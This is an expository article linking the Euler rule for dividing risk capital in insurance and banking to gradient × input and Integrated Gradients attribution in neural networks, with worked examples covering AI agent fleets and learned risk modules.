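# Euler capital allocation and gradient attribution for learned AI risk modules

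## Capital, risk measures and three ways an AI system can be a portfolio

In banking and insurance, capital allocation means dividing the capital that a firm holds against its total losses among the business lines, portfolios or contracts that produce those losses. A popular method, the Euler rule, gives each part a share equal to its exposure (roughly, its size) times the derivative of total risk with respect to that exposure. Researchers who explain neural networks compute the same kind of product, called gradient × input, to divide a network's output among its inputs. Both literatures are relevant when firms measure risk with trained models or hand work to groups of AI agents and want to know how much of the total risk belongs to each part.

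### Why firms hold capital and then divide it

Financial institutions do not know next year's losses, so they hold a stock of riskless assets to absorb unusual ones. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025) call this stock risk capital in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*. An insurer that expects claims of 100 million euros collects premiums to pay them. If claims reach 160 million in a very bad year, capital has to cover the other 60 million. Article 101 of the Solvency II directive, reproduced in the rulebook of the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, as *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, requires European insurers to hold enough capital for one year at a confidence level of 99.5 per cent. For existing business, this capital covers only unexpected losses.

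The buffer serves the whole firm, but it costs money because shareholders want a return on it. In *A tale of two allocations* (2026), Mohammed and Furman name performance measurement, pricing and capital budgeting as the reasons for splitting it. If a motor insurance line earns 4 million a year, its return is 20 per cent on 20 million of allocated capital but only 8 per cent on 50 million, and the lower return may lead the board to shrink the line. In *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007), Tasche adds a further reason, to detect concentrations, which are exposures large enough to threaten the firm by themselves.

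The EIOPA rulebook requires insurers to split their risk margin, an addition to liabilities for the cost of holding capital, among lines of business in a way that reflects each line's contribution to the capital requirement. *On a capital allocation principle coherent with the solvency 2 standard formula* (Baione, De Angelis and Granito, 2018) notes that Solvency II prescribes no method for allocating the requirement itself. Gründl and Schmeiser, cited by Tasche, conclude that insurers do not need capital allocation at all.

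An insurer's total risk is usually less than the sum of the risks of its separate lines, because the lines rarely have their worst years together. Suppose two independent lines have yearly results with standard deviations of 30 and 40 million. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of the combined result is √(30² + 40²) = 50 million. This is 20 million less than the sum of the two standard deviations, and the difference is the diversification effect. If the correlation between the lines is 0.5, the total rises to about 61 million, and if they are perfectly correlated, it reaches 70 million. Solvency II's standard formula uses the same arithmetic. An insurer computes a capital figure SCRᵢ for each of six "risk modules", such as market risk or life underwriting risk, and combines them as √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ SCRᵢ SCRⱼ), with correlations ρᵢⱼ that the regulator fixes for every company.

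Removing the lines one at a time errs in the other direction, allocating too little. Without the smaller line the total falls from 50 to 40, and without the larger one it falls from 50 to 30, so the differences of 10 and 20 sum to only 30. The Euler rule gives 18 and 32, which sum to 50. Confusingly, the literature uses nearly the same name for two quantities. Tasche uses "marginal risk contribution" for the total with a part minus the total without it, while Mohammed and Furman use "marginal contribution" for the derivative. It is safer to call the with-without difference the removal effect, which machine-learning researchers know as ablation, and to call exposure times derivative the Euler contribution.

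### Risk measures, exposure and homogeneity

A risk measure, such as the standard deviation above, is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into one number. A hypothetical set of 100 equally likely outcomes for next year will illustrate two others. In the five worst outcomes the firm loses 10, 12, 15, 20 and 43 million, and in the sixth worst it loses 9 million.

Value-at-Risk at 95 per cent is the smallest amount that losses have at least a 95 per cent chance of not exceeding. Here it is 9 million, since only five of the hundred outcomes are worse. Expected shortfall at 95 per cent is the average of those five, (10 + 12 + 15 + 20 + 43) / 5 = 20 million. If the worst outcome were 430 million instead of 43, Value-at-Risk would still be 9 million, but expected shortfall would rise to 97.4 million. Solvency II uses Value-at-Risk. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international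 standard for banks, uses expected shortfall for market risk, averaged over the worst 2.5 per cent of cases.

The choice of risk measure also matters for allocation. A risk measure is sub-additive if the risk of a combination never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts. Expected shortfall is always sub-additive, but Value-at-Risk is not. Two independent loans, each with a 0.7 per cent chance of losing 100, show the difference. At the 99 per cent level, each loan alone has a Value-at-Risk of zero, because its chance of default is below 1 per cent. The chance that at least one defaults is about 1.4 per cent, so the pair has a Value-at-Risk of 100. The expected shortfall is 70 for each loan alone and about 100.5 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 140.

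Exposure is the amount of a part that the firm holds. Tasche writes the portfolio's result as u₁X₁ + … + uₙXₙ, where Xᵢ is the uncertain result of one unit of part i and uᵢ is the exposure to it. A bank that raises its exposure to car loans from u = 1 to u = 1.1 holds a tenth more of the same loans, and the uncertain result per unit stays the same.

A function of the exposures is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all of them by any positive factor t multiplies the function by tᵏ. Standard deviation, Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall are homogeneous of degree 1, so doubling the portfolio above doubles its expected shortfall from 20 to 40 million. Variance is homogeneous of degree 2. Some totals, such as expected shortfall plus a fixed charge of 3 million, are not homogeneous of any degree. Doubling the portfolio raises this total from 23 to 43 million, a factor of about 1.87, and doubling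 it again raises the total to 83 million, a factor of about 1.93.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then usually applies a simple non-linear function. The most common choice in textbooks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples.

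A network with a single neuron can illustrate the rest. Suppose the inputs are 4 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and 2, and the bias is −1. The sum is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the ReLU outputs 3. If the inputs were 1 and 0, the sum would be −0.5 and the ReLU would output 0.

The gradient lists the derivative of the output with respect to each input. At the inputs 4 and 1 it is (0.5, 2), the same as the weights. An attribution assigns an output to the inputs or components that produced it. Gradient × input assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the first input and 2 × 1 = 2 to the second. These sum to 4 rather than the output of 3 because they leave out the bias of −1.

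### Three portfolios

Solvency II's risk modules are formulas written by officials, whereas a learned risk module gets its behaviour from training. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a design in which a trained model observes a deployed AI system and infers separate risk ratings for its datasets, its hardware and its models. They define AI risk as expected harm and write the total as approximately the sum of three component risks, which they acknowledge is an operational convention. The components interact, and the calibration determines which component's share includes each interaction. Anything to which somebody wants to assign a share of the total can be a module, including an agent that makes payments or a component deep inside a network, so "the portfolio" can mean at least three different things.

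In the most literal sense, the portfolio is a group of AI systems or agents whose financial losses add up. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated agents that handle customer accounts, using illustrative parameters, and computed the capital each would need at the 99 per cent level. One agent alone needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs $153. If all 256 run on the same base model, so that problems tend to hit many of them at once, each needs $782. That is about five times the figure for independent agents but only about a third of what a lone agent needs, so Nagaraj and Lee overstate their result when they write that a fleet on one model earns no diversification credit.

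*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) shows how correlated errors limit diversification among language-model agents in financial markets. Suppose N agents each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. At ρ = 0.1, the average error of 256 agents has about 10.4 per cent of the variance of a single agent's error, compared with 10 per cent for a million agents.

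*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents and a chief investment officer agent, and warns that a shared language model could turn 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". This danger is smaller than it sounds because the agents call conventional optimisation programs that differ from one another. Insurers face the same dependence across companies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a fault in one upstream model simultaneously reaches every insured firm that deployed it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) rates this risk as low or manageable so far but expects that to change quickly.

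Scaling an agent to 110 per cent here means that its loss grows by a tenth in every scenario, as when every transaction it handles becomes a tenth larger. Giving the agent a tenth more customers is slightly different, because the new customers bring partly independent losses. Risk can also grow more than proportionally with scale. Nagaraj and Lee drop homogeneity from their own risk measure because, they argue, human oversight saturates and areas of possible damage overlap as a deployment grows. They also argue that capital is the wrong remedy for irreversible harm. A reserve can cover a mistaken refund but can't recall a leaked dataset, so they would have firms make irreversible actions impossible in advance. If they are right, allocating capital among agents addresses only the harms that money can repair.

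Modules form a different kind of portfolio when a trained model combines their figures. For example, three modules might score an AI system for security flaws, privacy leaks and faulty advice, and a network trained on past incidents might turn the scores into one overall figure. Solvency II combines its risk figures with a fixed square-root formula, which Baione and colleagues note is homogeneous of degree 1 before insurers add operational risk and tax adjustments. Ordinary training does not give a network this property.

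Here 110 per cent means multiplying one score by 1.1 and running the aggregator again. Whether that makes sense depends on the unit of the score. Capital in euros can be scaled this way, but a probability of 0.95 would become 1.045, which is not a probability. Many classifiers produce log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not. Scaling up a module with a log-odds score of −2 by ten per cent gives −2.2, which lowers the probability from about 12 per cent to about 10 per cent.

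The parts of a portfolio can also be layers, neurons or attention heads within one network. Attention heads are components of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each head gathers information from other positions in the text, and several work in parallel within a layer. An experimenter can multiply a component's activation by 1.1 and let the later layers recompute. The single neuron above would then pass on 3.3 instead of 3. Multiplying its two weights by 1.1 and leaving the bias alone gives 3.4, so "ten per cent more of this neuron" is ambiguous even for a single neuron. Layers are more awkward because they work in series. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling two successive layers' activations by 1.1 each multiplies the output by 1.21. Exposure inside a network is also something an experimenter sets, rather than a business decision as it is for a fleet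 of agents.

Tasche cautions that the case for the Euler rule depends heavily on two assumptions: the portfolio's result is linear in the results of its parts, and the risk measure is homogeneous. Agents with additive losses satisfy the linearity assumption, but a trained aggregator and the inside of a network generally do not. The derivative may well exist in those cases, but using it to allocate capital needs a new justification.

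### When a gradient can serve as an allocation

Half of the question is whether the gradient attributions sum to the total, a property that finance calls full allocation and machine-learning researchers call completeness or conservation. Even rules written by hand can lack this property. *RiskTrace* (Sui and Tang, 2026) examined eleven frameworks for capital, margin and related charges and found that Euler contributions sum to the total without restriction in three, under added conditions in one, and not in general in the other seven. The paper also stresses that an allocation that suits one user may not suit another, because a risk manager who wants today's sensitivity, a desk head who is considering deleting a trade and a controller who needs a ledger that adds up want different numbers.

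The other half is whether the attributions treat the parts as a coherent allocation should. Baione and colleagues take the conditions from the actuarial theorist Michel Denault. No group of parts should be allocated more risk than it has on its own. Parts that add the same risk to every combination should be allocated the same amount. A part with a riskless return should be credited with exactly that return. Risk "on its own" has a plain meaning for agents in a fleet, but someone has to choose a definition for neurons. A split can satisfy full allocation and still break these conditions. With the two lines of 30 and 40 million, an accountant could allocate the entire 50 million to the smaller line. The allocations would add up to the total, but the smaller line would be charged for 20 million more risk than it has on its own.

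## The Euler rule: how it splits a total and why it is unique

The accountant in the last example could pick any split that added up. The Euler rule removes that freedom by basing each part's share on how much the total changes when the firm holds slightly more of that part. It is named after Leonhard Euler, whose theorem on homogeneous functions explains why the shares add up.

### Euler's theorem

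The portfolio is again a weighted sum, now written in terms of losses as L(u) = u₁L₁ + … + uₙLₙ. Tasche holds the joint distribution of the losses fixed and lets only the exposures uᵢ vary. Total risk is then a function of n numbers, f(u) = ρ(L(u)), where ρ is the risk measure.

Suppose f is homogeneous of degree 1, so that f(tu) = t f(u) for every positive t. Now differentiate both sides with respect to t. On the left, exposure i equals tuᵢ and grows at the rate uᵢ, so the chain rule gives the sum of uᵢ ∂f/∂uᵢ over all parts, evaluated at tu. On the right the derivative is simply f(u). Setting t = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

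f(u) = u₁ ∂f/∂u₁ + … + uₙ ∂f/∂uₙ

Each term on the right is the Euler contribution of one part. Conversely, if the equation holds at every u, the derivative of f(tu)/t with respect to t is zero. The ratio therefore equals its value at t = 1, which is f(u), so f(tu) = t f(u).

The two insurance lines from before are independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 in units of ten million. With exposures u₁ and u₂, their total standard deviation is f = √(9u₁² + 16u₂²), which equals 5 when both exposures are 1. At that point, the derivative with respect to u₁ is 9u₁/f = 9/5 = 1.8, and the derivative with respect to u₂ is 16u₂/f = 16/5 = 3.2. Because both exposures are 1, these derivatives are also the contributions, and they sum to 5. Raising u₁ by one per cent raises the total by about 0.018, which is 1.8 times 0.01.

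The Euler contributions add up to the total for a geometric reason. If we plot f as a surface above the plane of exposures, the tangent plane at the current portfolio u has height f(u) + Σ ∂f/∂uᵢ × (vᵢ − uᵢ) above any portfolio v. At the origin, its height is therefore f(u) minus the sum of the Euler contributions. Sui and Tang point out that the surface of a degree-1 function is a cone with its tip at the origin, so the tangent plane also passes through the origin and this difference is zero. In the example, the plane is 1.8v₁ + 3.2v₂, with no constant term. If the firm also had to hold a fixed charge of 1, the surface and the plane would both rise by 1. The total would be 6, but the contributions would still sum to 5.

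For a function of degree k, the same differentiation shows that the contributions sum to k times the total. The variance of the two-part portfolio is 25, but its contributions are 18 and 32, which sum to 50. Taking the square root first gives the standard deviation, 5, whose contributions are 1.8 and 3.2 and sum to the total. *Capital allocation and tail central moments for the multivariate normal mean-variance mixture* (2026) likewise applies the Euler rule to the k-th root of the k-th tail central moment. Tail central moments measure how widely losses spread among the worst cases. Dividing each contribution by k would also make the contributions sum to the total, and would give the same percentages. The first part's share is 36 per cent either way, as 9 out of 25 of the variance or 1.8 out of 5 of the standard deviation.

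The derivatives of a degree-1 function depend on the mix of the portfolio but not on its size. At exposures of 10 and 10 they are still 1.8 and 3.2. The Aumann–Shapley rule from game theory averages each derivative as all exposures rise in proportion from zero to their full size. For a degree-1 function, the derivatives are constant along that path, so each average equals the derivative at the full portfolio. This is why Scaringi and Bianchetti describe Euler as the special case of Aumann–Shapley for differentiable risk measures of degree 1.

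### Tasche's argument from return on capital

The accountant's split also adds up to the total, so adding up is not much of a reason to prefer a rule. Tasche asks what a manager would do with the numbers. Managers compare businesses by their return on risk-adjusted capital, or RORAC, which is expected profit divided by risk capital. The portfolio's RORAC is M/f(u), where M is the expected profit of the whole portfolio. If an allocation rule assigns part i capital kᵢ per unit, the part's RORAC is mᵢ/kᵢ, where mᵢ is its expected profit per unit.

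Tasche requires these figures to give the right signal. If a part's RORAC is higher than the portfolio's, holding slightly more of the part must raise the portfolio's RORAC. Kromer and Overbeck (2014), in *Suitability of Capital Allocations for Performance Measurement*, set out a fuller version from Tasche's earlier work, which also requires that if the part's RORAC is lower, holding slightly more of it must lower the portfolio's.

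Only the derivative meets this requirement. By the quotient rule, the derivative of M/f with respect to uᵢ is (mᵢ f − M ∂f/∂uᵢ)/f². When capital and its derivative are positive, this is positive exactly when mᵢ/(∂f/∂uᵢ) is greater than M/f. So if kᵢ equals ∂f/∂uᵢ, comparing mᵢ/kᵢ with M/f always correctly indicates whether a small increase in uᵢ raises or lowers M/f.

If kᵢ is below the derivative, the part's apparent RORAC, mᵢ/kᵢ, is higher than mᵢ/(∂f/∂uᵢ), and for some expected profits the portfolio's RORAC lies between the two. The part then looks better than the portfolio, but expanding it lowers the portfolio's RORAC. If kᵢ is above the derivative, then for some expected profits a part worth expanding looks worse than the portfolio.

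In the two-part portfolio, dividing capital in proportion to the standard deviations can lead the board to shrink a part it should expand. If the parts earn 0.4 and 0.6, the portfolio earns 1 on capital of 5, a return of 20 per cent. Proportional division charges the first part 5 × 3/7, or about 2.14, so its return appears to be 18.7 per cent. Because this is below the portfolio's 20 per cent, the board shrinks the part by a tenth, and the portfolio's return falls to 19.9 per cent. The Euler rule charges the part 1.8, which gives it a return of 22.2 per cent, so the board expands it instead. Expanding it by a tenth raises the portfolio's return to about 20.06 per cent.

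Uniqueness depends on requiring the right signal for every possible set of expected profits, which Kromer and Overbeck point out is a strong requirement. If the rule only had to work for profits of 0.4 and 0.6, any positive charge below 2 to the first part would have been a signal to expand it. The requirement is still reasonable, because profits change from year to year and a firm would not want to redesign its allocation rule each time.

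Kromer and Overbeck extend the result from expected profit to other measures of reward. Their proof can be illustrated with a reward that is always 20 per cent of the risk, so that no expansion can improve the ratio of reward to risk. One more unit of the first part adds reward at a rate of 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. If a rule charges that part 1.5 instead of 1.8, its return appears to be 24 per cent, and expansion looks worthwhile even though it would leave the ratio unchanged. They also show that when the risk measure is not differentiable, several allocations can satisfy a weaker version of the requirement.

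This argument holds without homogeneity, which matters only when the firm also wants the contributions to sum to the total. By Euler's theorem, the derivatives do that for every portfolio if and only if f is homogeneous of degree 1. If the firm measures risk by variance, for instance, the only contributions that give the right signals are 18 and 32, which sum to 50 rather than the total of 25. A firm that uses variance therefore has to choose between correct signals and full allocation.

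The signals also apply only to small changes, because the derivatives change as the firm acts on them. In Tasche's example of two credit portfolios, the best mix has about 70 per cent in one of them, and there both portfolios and the whole earn the same RORAC. If a manager can only include a part in full or leave it out, the right comparison uses the removal effect. Kromer and Overbeck prove this without assuming that the risk measure is smooth.

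### Contributions for three risk measures

**Standard deviation.** The variance of the total is the sum of uᵢuⱼ cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ) over all pairs of parts. Differentiating its square root gives a contribution, at exposures of 1, of

cov(Lᵢ, L) / σ(L),

the covariance of the part with the total divided by the standard deviation of the total. For independent parts the covariance with the total is just the part's own variance, which gives 9/5 and 16/5 again. With a correlation of 0.5 between the parts, the covariances with the total are 15 and 22, the total is √37 ≈ 6.08, and the contributions are about 2.47 and 3.62. With a correlation of −0.9 the total is only 1.84. The contributions are then −0.98 and 2.82, and the first part earns a credit because it hedges the second.

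Firms usually hold capital equal to a multiple c of the standard deviation, which multiplies every contribution by c. For a 99.5 per cent confidence level, Tasche gives c ≈ 2.6 assuming a normal distribution and c ≈ 14.1 using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

**Value-at-Risk.** Under smoothness conditions, the contribution of part i is

E[Lᵢ | L = VaR],

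the expected loss of the part given that the total loss sits exactly at the quantile. If the firm adds a small amount h of part i, each scenario's total loss shifts by h times the part's loss in that scenario. The quantile moves by the average shift among the scenarios located there. In a simulation only one scenario may lie exactly at the quantile, so estimates need smoothing.

**Expected shortfall.** Here the contribution is

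E[Lᵢ | L ≥ VaR],

the expected loss of the part over the worst cases. More of part i makes each of the worst cases worse by the part's loss in it. It may also push a scenario into the tail and another out, but scenarios that change places have almost equal total losses, so the exchange does not affect the derivative.

The portfolio of 100 equally likely outcomes from the previous section can illustrate both tail formulas. Suppose it consists of a motor line and a property line, and that the six worst outcomes divide as follows, in millions:

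| Outcome | Total loss | Motor | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 43 | 2 | 41 |
| Second worst | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Third worst | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Fourth worst | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Fifth worst | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Sixth worst | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The Euler contributions to the expected shortfall of 20 million are each column's average over the five worst rows, 6 million for motor and 14 million for property. The contributions to the Value-at-Risk of 9 million are the losses in the sixth row alone, 8 million for motor and 1 million for property. Motor's share of the risk is therefore 30 per cent under expected shortfall and 89 per cent under Value-at-Risk.

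Even two measures that use the same five rows can give different percentages. Mohammed and Furman compare expected shortfall with the geometric tail expectation, which replaces the ordinary average of the worst losses with their geometric mean. Both are homogeneous of degree 1. Under the geometric measure, a part's percentage is the plain average of its shares of the loss in each outcome. Property causes 95 per cent of the loss in the worst outcome but only 30 per cent in the fifth worst, and its average share over the five is 58 per cent. Expected shortfall gives 70 per cent because it weights each outcome by the size of the loss. Mohammed and Furman prove that the gap depends on the covariance, within the tail, between the total loss and the part's share of it. Parts that dominate the largest losses get a larger percentage under expected shortfall.

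Holden (2024), in *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation*, gives a case in which the Value-at-Risk formula looks unfair. Two independent assets each have a 0.75 per cent chance of a loss, which would be 200 for asset A and 100 for asset B. At the 99 per cent level the portfolio's Value-at-Risk is 100, a loss that occurs only when B fails and A does not. The Euler rule therefore charges B the entire 100 and A nothing, although A is just as likely to fail and would lose twice as much. The derivative is correct, since slightly more of A would leave Value-at-Risk at 100. The allocation looks unfair because Value-at-Risk does not depend on how large the losses beyond the quantile are. Expected shortfall at the same level is about 175.6, of which A contributes 150 and B about 25.6.

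Holden argues against using Value-at-Risk to set the capital, as Solvency II does, and the better-behaved expected shortfall to divide it. The example is a portfolio of two assets with equal expected profits but different tails. The best mix has 30 per cent in the lighter-tailed asset under Value-at-Risk and 70 per cent under expected shortfall. When Holden measured the total with one and divided it with the other, the two assets showed very different returns at the best mix, and equalising their returns moved the portfolio far from that mix. This follows from Tasche's result, because the signals are reliable only when the contributions are derivatives of the same function that determines the capital.

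### Other routes to the same rule

Tasche's argument is about managing a portfolio, whereas Michel Denault reached the Euler rule in 2001 from cooperative game theory, the study of how players can share a joint cost. He required that no group pay for more than its own risk, which gives every group a reason to stay. Parts can join a group fractionally, so "half of motor and a third of property" counts as a group. If f is smooth, only one division meets this condition. Each group's charge is a linear function of its exposures that must equal f at the full portfolio and never exceed f anywhere else, so its graph is a plane that touches the surface of f from below. A smooth surface has only one such plane at each point, the tangent plane, and its slopes are the derivatives of f.

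Michael Kalkbrener started from axioms in 2005. *The Marginal Cost of Risk in a Multi-Period Risk Model* (Bauer and Zanjani, 2013) summarises them as three conditions: allocations combine linearly when parts merge, no part receives more capital than it would need alone, and small changes to the portfolio cause only small changes in the allocation. The derivative is again the only allocation that satisfies them. Kalkbrener's argument and the game-theoretic one both need sub-additivity, but Tasche's does not.

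In 2001, Stewart Myers and James Read based their allocation on the value of default. Shareholders of an insolvent insurer can walk away from claims that the assets do not cover, and policyholders effectively pay for this option. Myers and Read differentiated the option's value with respect to the size of each line of business. They assumed normal or lognormal distributions, but *A Theory of Risk Capital* (Erel, Myers and Read, 2013) proves that these marginal default values add up for any joint distribution.

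Bauer and Zanjani also derive the rule from profit maximisation. Suppose a firm chooses its exposures and capital to maximise profit while keeping its risk no greater than its capital. At the best choice, the extra profit from one more unit of a line equals the cost of one more unit of capital times the derivative of risk with respect to that line. The Euler contribution is therefore the capital whose cost the line must cover.

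### Whether insurers need to allocate capital

Gründl and Schmeiser (2007), in *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies*, object to allocating capital among lines of business at all. They criticize the method of Myers and Read, showing that an insurer in that model can price its contracts without dividing up its capital. If holding capital involves frictional costs such as taxes, the suggested allocation may even lead to inappropriate prices. For decisions about expanding or shrinking a line, they recommend net present value, which compares today's value of the line's future income with that of its costs.

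Bauer and Zanjani explain that, without frictional costs, an insurer can use standard pricing theory to value each line's claims directly, allowing for the chance that it defaults, and capital needs no further return. An allocation also doesn't set money aside. A line with 18 million of allocated capital has no exclusive right to it, and the whole 50 million is available to pay any claim. "Capital allocation" is shorthand for allocating the cost of capital. If taxes and other frictions cost 4 per cent of capital a year, the firm has to recover 2 million from its customers, and the Euler rule assigns 720,000 of that to the first line and 1.28 million to the second.

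Erel and colleagues reject the view, which they attribute to Gründl and Schmeiser, that this cost behaves like fixed overhead, such as head-office rent. If the first line grows by a tenth, the firm needs about 1.86 million more capital to stay equally safe. If it does not raise the money, it must take capital from other lines or expose its policyholders to a higher risk of default. Treating capital as fixed and ignoring the change in safety would let the riskiest lines expand without being charged for the risk they add.

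This reply is convincing, but Erel and colleagues also concede some points. They recommend using net present value minus a charge for the risk capital that a project uses, which makes allocation part of the method that Gründl and Schmeiser prefer. They also accept that a firm cannot use marginal allocations to decide whether to enter or leave an entire business. The firm has to recalculate the allocations after any large change, and a firm with active trading positions might need to do so every quarter.

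The Euler rule is unique only for a given risk measure f, and the choice of f is harder to defend. Bauer and Zanjani (2011), in *The Marginal Cost of Risk, Risk Measures, and Capital Allocation*, call it arbitrary. They first work out what each exposure costs a profit-maximising firm with risk-averse counterparties, then find the risk measure whose derivatives equal those costs. The derivatives of expected shortfall generally don't. In their 2013 report, they add time to the model and find that if a firm can raise outside money after a bad year, allocating only its current capital no longer gives correct prices, except in special cases. The traditional methods still work if the firm counts all the financial resources it could draw on, includes the future costs of risk, and uses a risk measure that fits its business.

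A firm can also use the contributions without allocating any capital. *Marginal Decomposition of Risk Measures* discusses capital allocation as a possible application but does not particularly advocate it, and recommends the decomposition for understanding where a company's risk comes from. For that, the firm needs a suitable risk measure and its derivatives, but it doesn't need to decide who should pay for the capital.

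## When a network's gradient attribution is the Euler rule

The Euler rule requires only a function and its derivatives, so it can be applied to a neural network. If the network is homogeneous of degree 1, the gradient × input products add up to its output, as Euler contributions should. Many networks have this property when they are built without bias terms.

### Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients

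Gradient × input, which assigns xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ to input i of a network F, comes from linear models. If a credit score is 3 × income + 2 × savings, an analyst can explain it by listing the two products. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the gradient as the natural counterpart of these coefficients in a deep network, but also shows how the product can fail. Its example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient × input assigns nothing to the only input. Similarly, if an insurer's capital charge had an upper limit, every Euler contribution would be zero once the total reached that limit.

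Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of whatever the network responds to. The method averages each derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. The average slope is 0.5, so the input receives 2 × 0.5 = 1. For a real network, a computer usually approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

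These attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. As α grows, F changes at a rate equal to the sum of each partial derivative times its (xᵢ − xᵢ′), and integrating that rate gives the whole change. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when the model's numerical output matters, as when it estimates insurance premiums. It is one of several axioms they use to justify the method, most of which have a counterpart in capital allocation.

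| Axiom | Requirement for attributions | Counterpart in capital allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | They sum to F(x) − F(x′) | Full allocation |
| Sensitivity (a) | If only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, that input gets a non-zero amount | A lone part with non-zero risk gets a non-zero charge, which full allocation implies |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | An input that never affects the output gets zero | A part whose return is always zero gets no charge |
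| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal amounts | Parts that add the same risk to every combination get equal charges |
| Linearity | For a weighted sum of two networks, the attributions are the same weighted sum | If capital is a weighted sum of two risk measures, so are the charges |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | Charges depend on the risk function, not on the software |

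Gradient × input satisfies all of these except completeness and sensitivity (a). The capital allocation axioms and the network axioms do not match perfectly. Kalkbrener's linearity condition is about merging parts under a single risk measure, while linearity in the table is about combining two functions. Denault's requirement that no group should pay for more than its own risk has no counterpart among the network axioms.

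### The same rule in insurance

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients was already known in economics as the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing rule of 1974. In that setting, F is the cost of a project, the inputs are the participants' demands, the baseline is zero demand, and the attributions are the participants' shares of the cost. Denault (2001) recommended the rule for financial risk in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*. Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde (2019) write in *A generalization of the Aumann-Shapley value for risk capital allocation problems* that the existing literature on capital allocation advocates an equivalent rule.

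Actuaries need the integral when capital does not grow in proportion to the portfolio. *To split or not to split* (Tsanakas, 2009) studies convex risk measures, under which capital per unit of exposure can rise as the portfolio grows. When it does, the plain derivatives no longer sum to the total capital, so Tsanakas proposes the Aumann–Shapley rule, which uses the integral.

One of these measures is the exponential risk measure, (1/a) ln E[exp(aL)], where L is the loss and a is a positive constant. For a normally distributed loss with mean zero, it equals a/2 times the variance. With a = 0.4 and the two independent insurance lines from before, whose total variance is 25, the total risk is 0.2 × 25 = 5. Multiplying each line's exposure by its derivative gives 3.6 and 6.4, which sum to 10, twice the total. Scaling both exposures by a fraction α also scales the derivatives by α, so averaging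 the derivatives over α from 0 to 1 halves them. The two lines' shares are then 1.8 and 3.2, which sum to 5.

### Why homogeneity makes the rules agree

The halving is a case of a general identity, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove for networks. Suppose that F is homogeneous of degree k, with k at least 1, so that F(αx) = αᵏ F(x) for every positive α. Differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ. The chain rule gives α ∂F/∂xᵢ(αx) on the left, and the right side is αᵏ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x). Dividing by α gives

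∂F/∂xᵢ(αx) = αᵏ⁻¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

The derivative at any point between zero and x is therefore a known multiple of the derivative at x. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients becomes

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x) × ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα = (1/k) × xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

For k = 2, the factor is one half, as with the exponential measure. For k = 1, the factor is 1, so Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and the Euler rule all give the same numbers, and one gradient evaluation replaces the integral. Earlier work had established this equivalence only for linear models, but homogeneous functions can be far from linear.

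The converse also holds, up to an additive constant. If the two attributions agree at every input, completeness implies that the products xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ sum to F(x) − F(0) everywhere. By Euler's theorem, F − F(0) is then homogeneous of degree 1. A network without this property can still satisfy the equality at some inputs by coincidence.

A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous of degree 1 because every step preserves scaling. If all inputs are multiplied by a positive factor t, so is every weighted sum in the first layer. ReLU(tz) equals t ReLU(z), so the activations are multiplied by t as well, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. Adding a bias generally removes this property because the bias does not scale with the inputs. Hesse and colleagues show that other common components preserve scaling, including average pooling, max pooling and skip connections,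 which carry a layer's input past it. Softmax, which turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, does not preserve scaling, so the result applies to the scores before softmax.

The following network has two hidden neurons and no biases:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the network's inputs are capital figures of 3 and 1, in millions, from two risk modules. The neurons output 5 and 2, so the total is 7. Both neurons are active, so the total's derivatives with respect to the two inputs are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 − 1 = 1. Gradient × input assigns 3 × 2 = 6 to the first module and 1 × 1 = 1 to the second, which sum to 7.

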